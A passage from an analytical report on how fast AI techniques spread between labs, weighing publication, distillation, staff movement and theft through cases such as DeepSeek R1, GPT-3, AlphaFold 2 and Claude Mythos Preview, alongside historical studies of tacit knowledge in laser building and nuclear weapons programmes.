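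Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought other labs' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall's argument is more useful here because it concerns whether DeepSeek needed OpenAI's examples. But most teams that repeat the recipe start from base models trained on the same web, with the same AI-written answers in it, so their success doesn't show whether the recipe would work with a base model that had never seen any.

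### Who DeepSeek's researchers were

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, Hoover Institution, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's five main papers between January 2024 and February 2025. The data came from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that records where authors worked, which had affiliations for 201 of them.

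| Authors with known affiliations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 201 | 100% |
| Chinese institutions only, throughout their careers | 111 | 55% |
| Any American institution, at any time | 49 | 24% |
| American institution for just one year | 31 | 15% |
| American institution for five years or more | 9 | 4% |

DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than early press reports suggested. The median author on its five papers had 249 citations, and the 31 people who worked on all five had a median of 501. OpenAI's o1 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, had 265 authors with a median of 338. Of the 28 people in DeepSeek's core group of 31 whose affiliations are known, half had spent time outside China and eight had been in the United States.

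The role of departures depends mainly on where in the United States the DeepSeek researchers had been. Zegart and Johnston list 65 institutions, nearly all universities, hospitals and companies outside AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and Google appears only once, as the current employer of one DeepSeek author. Someone who was at Google in early 2025 had either left DeepSeek or never worked there full-time, so this entry is not evidence that a Google researcher took a technique to DeepSeek.

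The match may be to the wrong person. The list also includes Pfizer, a maker of fuel cells, Boston Children's Hospital and a charity for infants, which are unlikely employers for language-model researchers. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex sometimes merges people who share a name, a serious problem with Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet. Zegart and Johnston give Peiyi Wang as an example of a researcher who moved to the United States and stayed, with a current post at Boston College, but the R1 paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with jointly creating R1-Zero, so these are probably two different people. Such errors would mostly add foreign careers that DeepSeek's staff never had, so the true share with American experience may be well below 24%.

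The data could also miss a researcher who spent a year at OpenAI without putting their name on a paper, because OpenAlex gets job histories from published papers and frontier labs publish little. A simple check would be to compare the 265 names in the o1 system card with DeepSeek's author lists. Zegart and Johnston used both lists for citation counts and don't report any overlap. Even a complete comparison would miss advisers and anyone DeepSeek chose not to credit.

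Someone who knew how o1 worked would have had little time to join DeepSeek before R1-Lite-Preview came out in November 2024. None of the accusations against DeepSeek identifies such a person, although OpenAI had a strong interest in naming one and would have known who had left. Together with the career data, this makes a hire from the o1 team unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out. Many of DeepSeek's researchers had spent a year or more at a good university abroad, but that gives people general skill rather than knowledge of another company's methods.

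### How much to credit to each route

The table separates accidental distillation, through AI-written pages on the web, from deliberate distillation.

| Route | What it probably gave DeepSeek | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The ancestor of its training algorithm and some of its software | Very high |
| Inference from the announcement | The knowledge that large-scale reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked | High that it helped, low on how many months it saved |
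| Independent discovery | The working recipe, including rewards for final answers only and no search | Fairly high |
| Distillation, accidental | Some of the base model's skill | High that it happened, low on how much it mattered |
| Distillation, deliberate | Little or nothing for reasoning, possibly some help with everyday requests | Moderate |
| Staff movement | No known inside knowledge of o1 | Moderate to high |
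| Theft | Nothing that OpenAI has publicly alleged | Moderate |

The table has no row for conversations between friends at different companies, and no available evidence can rule them out. A one-sentence tip from someone at OpenAI would leave no trace in any career database. The finding that DeepSeek worked out the recipe itself therefore depends partly on DeepSeek's own account and on the fact that Moonshot published almost the same recipe on the same day.

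If that account is right, R1 is a rare case where the baseline lag can be observed directly. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model 69 days after o1's announcement without hiring anyone who had worked on o1. Someone who left the o1 team on the day of the announcement could have saved DeepSeek at most 69 days, and in practice less, because DeepSeek would still have had to run the training. This limit applies to a company that had been practising with the algorithm since February, and to a technique whose main idea OpenAI had just announced. Someone who left OpenAI that spring, before o1 was announced, could have saved DeepSeek considerably more time.

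## Other cases: GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, the copies of R1 and Claude Mythos

o1's method is only one technique, and DeepSeek was unusually well prepared to match it. In four other cases, the original developer disclosed different amounts. OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3. DeepMind gave only an outline of AlphaFold 2 for the first seven months. DeepSeek published R1's recipe and weights, and Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Followers took anything from days to two years, depending on who was trying and what counts as a match.

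### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper described the model's design, settings and results, and showed that a model trained with far more compute than earlier ones could do tasks nobody had trained it for. OpenAI kept the weights and training software private and sold access to the model.

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier found that by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders couldn't have known this. Cottier estimates that DeepMind held the paper back for about nine months, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Google's own AI labs, then separate from DeepMind, took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM.

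The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was OPT-175B, which Meta published in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture as the original, was trained from scratch and scores within 2% of the original.

Meta spent little of that time building the model. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, compared with 92 days for OpenAI's original project. Another four months passed between the end of training and the paper. The remaining 16 months or so came before Meta's project began, when the key idea was already in print. In the waiting-time model, Meta's wait for the idea was therefore zero, and most of the lag was spent neither waiting for the idea nor building the model.

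Money is part of the explanation. Cottier estimates that compute, including experiments and failed runs, cost OpenAI $49 million and Meta $6 million. Developers that waited had better software as well as better chips. By then, Nvidia and others had released free tools for training a model across thousands of chips, which filled a gap that OpenAI had left on purpose. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of tools and smaller discoveries makes a sought-after model easier to copy.

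Compute was the main constraint for most developers, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, but he warns that this comparison can mislead because skilled people can be scarce even when paying them costs little. He is also 85% confident that every such model known by mid-2022 came from a company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one.

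Google and DeepMind had enough compute and expertise. Cottier thinks they lacked only the insight that these models would be so useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. An employee who moves between labs can pass that on in an afternoon. DeepMind had recently hired someone from OpenAI, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who joined in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who later built Gopher started scaling up language models soon after he joined, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. This doesn't show that he brought the idea with him, but it does mean that DeepMind, the quickest follower, had both a head start and someone from the leading lab.

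#### What would have happened without the paper

Cottier also tried to work out how early GPT-3 was. He combined three guesses about when the field would have expected such a model:

- The average trend in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the actual date. He gave this a weight of 30%.
- A version of the trend that allowed for unusually large models pointed to July 2020, two months after. He gave this 50%.
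- A researcher who had trained large models elsewhere thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs in this direction about a year early. He gave this 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 17. It measures how surprising GPT-3 was. Cottier guessed that the wait without OpenAI's papers would be six months, which is shorter presumably because only one other lab had to make the discovery.

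Rethink Priorities left staff leaks and espionage out of the study because they didn't seem to have mattered so far. Cottier also says he couldn't tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement that followed had sped up Google and DeepMind. Researchers would still have changed jobs in a world without the paper, so his six-month baseline lag may already include the effect of whatever they passed on. If they passed on a lot, the true baseline lag was longer than six months.

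### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists had spent decades trying to predict that shape from the chain's sequence. Every two years, teams test their programs in a contest called CASP, on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind won the 2020 contest with AlphaFold 2. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

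DeepMind announced the result on 30 November 2020. Its researchers outlined the design in a talk and a short summary, but did not publish the full method or the code until 15 July 2021. So for seven and a half months, anyone who wanted to copy AlphaFold 2 knew the problem was solvable and had the scores and a sketch of the network.

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington worked from that sketch and released a preprint on its own program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, a month before DeepMind published. Epoch AI describes RoseTTAFold as "pretty close". It was clearly better than earlier methods but still less accurate than AlphaFold 2 when both papers came out.

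The Baker laboratory had more expertise than a typical outsider. It had written protein-folding software for more than twenty years, and its entry had come second to DeepMind's at the 2020 contest. A university laboratory is unlikely to have hired people away from DeepMind, so the Baker laboratory's result is reasonable evidence of what an expert group can do with an outline alone.

The remaining accuracy took longer. A group led from Columbia University trained its own version of AlphaFold 2 from scratch and matched the original in 2022. By then it had DeepMind's full paper and the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. With GPT-3, the fastest follower had secretly overtaken the leader before a company that was in no hurry made an exact copy. The fastest follower of AlphaFold 2 reached most of its accuracy with very little information, and others needed full publication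 and another year to match it.

### Copying R1 from its published recipe

DeepSeek published R1's weights and recipe in January 2025 but did not release the training data or most of the settings. Anyone copying R1 only had to implement the recipe.

Small copies appeared almost immediately. Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, led a project called TinyZero, which trained a model with three billion weights to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The team gave the model a prompt and rewarded right answers, without providing worked examples. The model learned to check its attempts and try alternatives, much as R1-Zero had. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, put the project's computing cost at under $30.

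The Tom's Hardware headline *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30* is fair if "core technologies" means the training method. Pan's team showed within two weeks that the method wasn't a fluke and didn't need a giant model. But the team's model had less than a two-hundredth as many weights as R1 and had learned an arithmetic game, so nobody could have used it in place of R1.

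The most ambitious public attempt to reproduce R1 came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. Its staff started a community project about a week after R1's release. They planned to train small models on R1's outputs, as DeepSeek had, then repeat the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally show the whole sequence from a base model to a finished one.

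The Hugging Face team moved quickly at first. By 2 February, according to its progress report *Open-R1*, it had run DeepSeek's six distilled models, got within about three points of DeepSeek's reported scores on MATH, and added GRPO, DeepSeek's training algorithm, to the company's free software. The team was struggling to generate training data, because R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens and the model ran efficiently only when spread over 32 high-end chips. Meyer (2025) reported in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* that Hugging Face's Lewis Tunstall expected a first complete demonstration, from data to finished models, within a few weeks.

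Hugging Face had a published recipe and help from outside volunteers, but the first and easiest step took until 26 May, 126 days after R1's release. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), the project's page, shows the resulting model with seven billion weights scoring 52.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's equivalent. The page doesn't mark the other two steps as complete, and there is no other sign that Hugging Face finished them. It may have lost interest as better open-weight models came out.

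#### How close the copies came

This table shows some results that other teams had reached by about a hundred days after R1's release. Most are from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. "Reinforcement learning alone" means the team started from a base model and used no worked examples.

| Model | Weights | Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 |
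| DeepSeek's own smaller test | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 |
| DAPO | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 50.0 |
| VAPO | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 60.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero (Xiaomi) | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning alone | 56.4 |
| AM | 72 billion | Distillation from R1 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on a model distilled from R1 | 79.7 |

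Small differences in these scores mean little. When Hugging Face retested one of DeepSeek's distilled models, it got 63.0% where DeepSeek had reported 70.0%.

The two models that came close to R1's own 79.8% both learned from R1's outputs. With reinforcement learning alone, the best of the 32-billion-weight models was still more than 17 points behind R1-Zero. This could mean that DeepSeek had withheld something important. But DeepSeek had run the same experiment at that size and got only 47.0%, and several outside teams beat it. At equal size, then, the know-how that DeepSeek kept to itself wasn't holding them back, and most of the gap to R1-Zero probably came from the much larger base model. (DeepSeek may not have tried very hard with its smaller test, which it ran to make a point about distillation.)

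Outside teams also worked out some of the missing settings themselves, including how far to loosen the two parts of GRPO that restrain how much training changes the model. The DAPO team found that it helped to raise the limit on how much more likely an answer could become, for much the same reason DeepSeek later gave. Five of the projects in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, including DAPO, dropped the drift penalty. Two others kept it and also did well, so that setting can't have been essential.

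Choosing practice problems took more work. Ji and colleagues tested three sets of problems on a small model distilled from R1. It learned best from problems it solved only some of the time, as the GRPO formula predicts. It learned less from a harder set, on which its average reward started at 0.17, because it often got every attempt wrong. To sort the problems this way, the team had to run several models on each one many times, which it described as costly. Several other projects found that many of the problems no model could solve were unusable, because the answer key was wrong or the program couldn't check the answer. A DeepSeek researcher could have saved these teams some wasted runs.

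Larger companies had overtaken R1 on the AIME by the same date. ByteDance's Seed-Thinking-v1.5 scored 86.7% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 85.7%. Both companies had plenty of chips and large base models of their own, and Alibaba had released a reasoning model two months before R1 came out. Their results are evidence that a big developer could match R1 within about three months, but they don't show how much DeepSeek's paper helped.

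### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Mythos finished one of the simulated network attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses as tests, and by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it too.

The interval is at most about eight weeks, shorter than any of the lags above except those for toy-sized copies of R1. That is almost certainly too short for OpenAI to have learned of Mythos and then built a new model from scratch. Epoch AI uses three months as a rough figure for a training run alone, and GPT-5.5 also had to go through testing. Even someone who left Anthropic on 24 February, the day its employees got access to Mythos, would have arrived too late to influence the pretraining of a model that was ready by May.

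OpenAI must therefore have been working on something similar before the announcement. Post-training is the exception, since a lab can do a round of it in days or weeks, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. If Mythos got its hacking ability from a particular kind of reinforcement learning, OpenAI could in principle have heard about it in April and applied it to a model it already had. But it would still have needed a suitable base model and a large collection of hacking exercises, and it's unlikely to have built these in eight weeks.

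The dates don't distinguish between several explanations for parallel work. OpenAI and Anthropic may both have trained larger models on better data and got better hacking as a by-product, in which case a departing researcher had no secret technique to give away. Each may instead have found the same technique independently after reading the same papers. Or a researcher who moved between the labs in 2025, or a conversation between friends, may have set both on the same course. Staff movement would then have mattered a great deal, even though the two labs seemed to get there at the same time. An eight-week gap is good evidence against leaks after the announcement but almost no evidence about earlier ones.

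The match also covers only one test. Two models that both finish a simulated attack may differ in how often they finish it or how long they take, and neither company has published enough about its training to show whether their methods were alike.

Mythos was much harder to match for developers further behind. Chinese developers would need about 11 months, according to scaling01's projection, and Epoch AI's figures for October 2026 imply that the best open-weight model was then, at best, just reaching Mythos's level in cybersecurity. Restricted access hinders distillation, the cheapest way to catch up. On the day Mythos was announced, Epoch AI pointed out that leading labs could keep their strongest models for themselves or a few customers, which would make distillation difficult for rivals with less compute.

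The same departures would therefore save these two kinds of follower very different amounts of time. Suppose that departures alone would deliver the technique after six months on average, and that the other routes would take two months for OpenAI and 11 for a Chinese developer. By the formula for waiting times, departures save OpenAI half a month and the Chinese developer about seven months. This calculation treats the whole lag as waiting for knowledge. Since much of the Chinese lag probably comes from a shortage of chips, seven months is too high, but departures would still save the Chinese developer more time than OpenAI.

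### Techniques that nobody has matched

Each of these techniques is on the list because somebody matched it and wrote about it, so the set is probably too fast.

Cottier looked for failed attempts to replicate GPT-3 as well as successful ones, so the estimate can be corrected for failures. Of the two explicit attempts he knew of, Meta's succeeded 23 months after OpenAI's paper, and EleutherAI's had not succeeded by November 2022, 30 months after the paper. EleutherAI got free computing from a cloud company and trained a model with 20 billion weights, but used less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Counting only the success gives an estimate of 23 months. Dividing the total time by the number of successes, as for unmatched techniques, gives (23 + 30) / 1, or 53 months. That is more than double the first estimate, though two attempts are far too few for a reliable figure.

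EleutherAI may also have had less reason to continue after March 2022, when DeepMind published research showing that a much smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. Researchers can leave a technique unmatched because they have found something better, not only because it is difficult.

Other slow matches come from groups that set themselves stricter conditions. As of November 2022, Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes its data and code along with its weights. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B*, published in March 2025, claims in its title to present the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released in 2022. Companies that disclosed less had passed GPT-3.5 long before, so the delay reflects the constraints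 of doing everything in public more than any secret of OpenAI's.

Selection can also make techniques seem to spread more slowly than they do, because companies keep some matches to themselves. DeepMind had passed GPT-3 after seven months, but there was no public sign of it for another year. This probably happens more often now that labs publish less, and it affects the large closed labs most.

Case studies usually report the lag of the first follower to succeed. If seven equally good followers each take seven months on average, with a chance of success that stays constant over time, the first will succeed after one month on average. For o1, the first follower took 65 days, but the median of the seven listed earlier was 98 days and the average was 129. Meta still had no reasoning model after almost seven months. A researcher who leaves a lab goes to one particular company, so the relevant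 lag is that company's own, which is usually longer than the first follower's.

Some techniques may remain unreplicated even in cases that count as matched. o1 is one such case, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether rivals ever matched its learned scoring function or whatever made its training so data-efficient.

o1 was among the quicker techniques to match, and among the cheaper. The quick followers had in common that they were nearly there already. DeepMind was scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, Baker's laboratory was runner-up in the protein contest, DeepSeek had its training algorithm seven months before o1, and OpenAI must have been training GPT-5.5 before it heard of Mythos. In the table below, a dash means that there is no usable estimate.

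| Case | What the original developer had disclosed | Time to the match | Cost to the follower | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: better model (Gopher, DeepMind) | Design, settings and results, but no weights or training software | 7 months, made public after about 18 | – | Seeing how much scale would help |
| GPT-3: deliberate copy (OPT-175B, Meta) | The same | 23 months | $1.7 million for the final run, about $6 million in all | Compute, then expertise |
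| AlphaFold 2: near match (RoseTTAFold, University of Washington) | Results and an outline of the design | Under 7 months | – | Working out the details |
| o1: first comparable models (Moonshot, DeepSeek) | The main idea and two graphs | 65 to 69 days, or 130 for R1 | $294,000 for R1, not counting the base model or earlier experiments | Finding out which training method worked |
| R1: the training effect in a tiny model (TinyZero) | Recipe and weights, but not the data or most settings | Under 2 weeks | Under $30 | Very little |
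| R1: complete public copy (Hugging Face) | The same | One step of three after 126 days | – | Compute and practice problems |
| Mythos Preview: one hacking test (GPT-5.5, OpenAI) | Results, with access for selected organisations | At most about 8 weeks | – | Unknown, since OpenAI was already working in parallel |

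## What researchers carry that papers leave out

DeepMind, DeepSeek and David Baker's laboratory followed quickly partly because they already employed people with closely related experience. A company without such people has to get that experience elsewhere, most obviously by hiring someone who has it. This is the best argument against the claim that departures add little. If the hardest part of a technique is know-how that nobody writes down, other companies can't learn it from papers and announcements, however soon they appear.

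Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people pick up by doing the work. Some of it, such as which experiments failed, is tacit only because nobody has wanted to write it down, and a rival could get most of its value from a phone call. Researchers can't explain other parts, such as their feel for which experiment to run next, so a rival can get those only by working alongside them or by spending years on similar work.

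### Seven laboratories and one laser

The classic study of tacit knowledge is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), in which the sociologist Harry Collins traced how British physicists learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. The laser cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of the laser, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

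Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. One of the Canadians told him that an article always contains enough to show that its authors have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff transfers. Even then, first attempts often failed.

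In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes someone building a laser from a circuit diagram. The builder naturally puts the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have seen the metal frame that holds the capacitor up near the electrode, and would have built one.

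The experts often didn't know which details mattered either. One laboratory with a working laser gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this one problem by talking to each other. All of them had already heard that the laser was possible and roughly how it worked, so the six months were lost in building it.

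The study supports the value of personal contact more clearly than the value of departures. Only four of the twelve transfers of knowledge that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period, and the other eight relied on visits and calls. But the Canadians received visitors from all over the world, whereas OpenAI doesn't let Google's engineers observe its training runs. If visits are impossible, hiring may be the only way left to get the same help. It also took detailed technical questioning for Collins to discover that scientists would answer a visitor's questions honestly but volunteer nothing. Visitors often don't know what to ask, so hiring has the further advantage that the new colleague is still there when the machine fails.

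Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. A British government laboratory and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, although neither had thought of the simpler version.

Better instructions can replace some of the personal contact. By 1974 a journal had published a design with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American team that set out to follow it still phoned the authors first, and changed its electrode material as a result. Collins returned to the problem in a study of sapphire crystals, whose "quality factor" measures how little energy they lose when they vibrate. Western physicists spent years trying to repeat Russian measurements from about two decades earlier. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) again stresses personal contact, but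 also suggests that a small addition to published reports would make such results easier to reproduce.

### Weapons designers

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists of science MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to recreate much of the skill.

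They based this partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. In *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article, MacKenzie reports the designers' view that a newcomer with the right physics background takes five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One of them tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up.

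Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project worked out the basic idea quickly, but building the weapon took much longer. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, guessed that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By April 1943 the idea was clear enough for a colleague to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Turning it into a weapon took another 27 months and a technical staff of about 3,000. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that the physicists had underestimated the engineering, and that technological skill proved as important as knowledge of physics.

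Documents did not remove this difficulty. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, and gave its designers access to what Los Alamos had written down. Livermore's first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the tower holding the device standing. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis attributes the failures partly to inexperience, though the designers had also deliberately tried materials and methods that Los Alamos hadn't used.

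MacKenzie lists several reasons for caution. Some of the designers' statements came out of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which gave the designers a motive to emphasise skills that only testing could keep alive. They also worked on highly refined weapons, and a crude one needs less judgement. Most importantly, five other countries had exploded nuclear weapons by the time he wrote, recreating the know-how for themselves, generally without much personal contact with earlier programmes. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. In the lag model, this means a longer but finite build time.

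### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment Livermore ran in the 1960s, when officials worried about which country would be next, or "Nth", to get the bomb. In May 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates who had never worked on weapons, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. A third, Robert Selden, also new to weapons work, joined them in 1965.

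Livermore tried harder than most experimenters to keep tacit knowledge out. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the physicists could send technical questions to the laboratory's experts only in writing. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, says this was meant to prevent hints from raised eyebrows or surprised expressions. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the summary report, told them the bomb would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

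If that is right, three newcomers replaced years of apprenticeship with reading and calculation. Unlike the wartime scientists, they knew that a bomb was possible and could use twenty years of published research on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics.

Whether the design would have worked is uncertain. Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear weapons, points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the censored report quotes two Livermore reviewers whose own calculations disagreed with the newcomers' figures, and who thought confidence in the predicted yield was unwarranted. He sees no evidence that the design was a success, although Frank called the experiment a success in secret briefings to officials. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment didn't test the skills of machinists, explosives workers and everyone else needed to build one from a design. Nor did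 it test whether a poor country could get the nuclear material. The summary report estimated that a suitable reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million in 1960s money.

The experiment also had no comparison group. To measure what an insider adds, Livermore would have needed a second, otherwise identical team that included one experienced weapons designer. The closest evidence is the physicists' account of misjudging how long their work would take. Late in 1965 they thought they were a month or two from a final design, but it took them about another year. They wrote that they would have submitted their earlier, cruder design if they had known. An experienced colleague could probably have warned them, which might have saved them much of that year. Frank also thought they suffered from never having to defend their ideas to a larger group.

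Ability matters too. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank said no, because these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. AI companies that hope to catch up without hiring from frontier labs will also need very good people.

### What spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet bomb project is a rare case in which historians have tried to estimate how much a leak sped up replication. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos, passed documents on the American design to Soviet intelligence. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after starting a full-scale effort. Historians commonly say that espionage saved it one or two years. On that estimate, the project would have taken five or six years without espionage, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

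This estimate depends on a judgement about what Soviet physicists would otherwise have done, which nobody can check. But there is a good reason it isn't larger. As Dennis points out, the Soviet Union had the plans but still had to build an entire nuclear industry, and its scientists had to work out many of the practices that the Americans had developed. If the nuclear material was always going to arrive last, knowing the design early could save time only by preventing mistakes. The follower missing ten techniques was in the same position when a newcomer brought it the nine easy ones.

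Fuchs's spying also allows a comparison between a person and his papers. The Soviet Union had documents from Fuchs, who returned from Los Alamos to Britain to work on atomic research. Britain didn't test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. This suggests that one well-informed person makes less difference than the money and priority a project gets. It doesn't show that documents are more useful than people, because Britain started later and spent much less.

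Pakistan may be a more extreme case. According to press reports that Dennis treats cautiously, China gave it blueprints for a bomb in 1982 and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its engineers still had to learn how to build a bomb. These cases suggest that a stolen AI recipe may save a follower less work than it seems to, and that a departing researcher who takes no files may save it work that the recipe can't.

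### What companies gain from hiring

Weapons programmes are few and secretive, but economists can study thousands of ordinary companies. They have found that rivals learn about new work fairly quickly and put it to use much more slowly. Mansfield's survey of 100 American firms found that details of a new product or process leak within about a year, and that rivals generally know of a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. If a product takes three years to develop, competitors will therefore generally have heard of it by about halfway through.

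Using what a rival knows seems to take longer than learning it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study of the American economy, found that the most common delay before one company's work cited another's was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology, using the same companies and method for both. These figures can't be compared directly with Mansfield's, because a citation appears only after the citing company has done some work of its own. That extra work is roughly what the build time measures, though.

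Poeschl and Foster (2023) review studies of how knowledge moves with workers. One of them, Almeida and Kogut (1999), found that knowledge spread between companies mainly through the movement of key engineers and patent holders. A later study of semiconductor patents, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), confirmed that companies learn from the engineers they hire. The effect was stronger when the newcomer's expertise was far from what the company already knew, when the newcomer worked outside the company's main area, and when the company was less tied to its established approach.

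Poeschl and Foster report that workers tend to move to closely related industries, where they can use what they know. If the semiconductor result carries over to AI, a leading lab that poaches from another leading lab learns relatively little from the hire, and most moves may be of this kind. A company just starting on reasoning models would learn more from the same researcher, if it had the chips and staff to act on the advice.

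Some of the knowledge spreads beyond the new employer. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) studied inventors who moved abroad and found that the new country gained more than the hiring company did. The company that lost the inventor also gained, because it began to learn from the inventor's new colleagues and country. Counting only what hiring companies learn would miss both effects. But these studies all rely on patents or citations, where a frontier lab's most valuable know-how seldom appears.

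### The equivalent in training a model

Training a large language model takes practical knowledge that papers often leave out. Meta published some of this knowledge in 2022, when it released the log its engineers kept while training OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take more than a hundred machines out of service. When the model's error suddenly shot up, the engineers found that they could often rescue the run by going back to an earlier saved version of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

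Readers of the log learn that such failures are normal and what one team did about them. The team's engineers presumably learned more, such as which worrying graphs turned out to be harmless. A company without that experience might stop a healthy run, or spend another week and thousands of chips on a run that can't be saved. This is one reason Cottier ranked expertise as the second-largest obstacle to copying GPT-3, after compute.

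The table sets out the main kinds of know-how. The last two columns are estimates based on the cases in this report, not measurements.

| Know-how | What a departing researcher can pass on | How a follower could get it otherwise | What it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiments failed | Nearly everything, in a conversation | Repeating them | Build time, or the wait if the failures point to the idea |
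| Which data to use, and in what mixture | Rough proportions and sources, but not the data | Tests on small models, or buying from the same suppliers | Build time |
| Settings for large runs | The ones they remember | Published recipes, and tests that may mislead at full size | Build time |
| Debugging | Habits, and a memory of past failures | Published logs, free software and their own failed runs | Build time |
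| Judgement about what to try next | Little in words, much by working there | Years of practice | Build time, and the wait for later techniques |

Most of this shortens the build, but judgement also helps a company to find the next idea, which nobody has announced.

Some people in the industry think this kind of know-how matters less than outsiders imagine. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article based on anonymous conversations in Beijing, describes how Chinese labs catch up. A leading lab might pay a supplier around $10 million for expertly labelled examples and get one or two months of exclusive use. Afterwards, Chinese labs allegedly buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million and train an existing open-weight model on it. If so, a lag of a few months would consist largely of waiting for the exclusive period to end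 and then training the model. On this account, pretraining experience from a famous lab adds little, because an open-weight base model already contains the results of someone else's pretraining.

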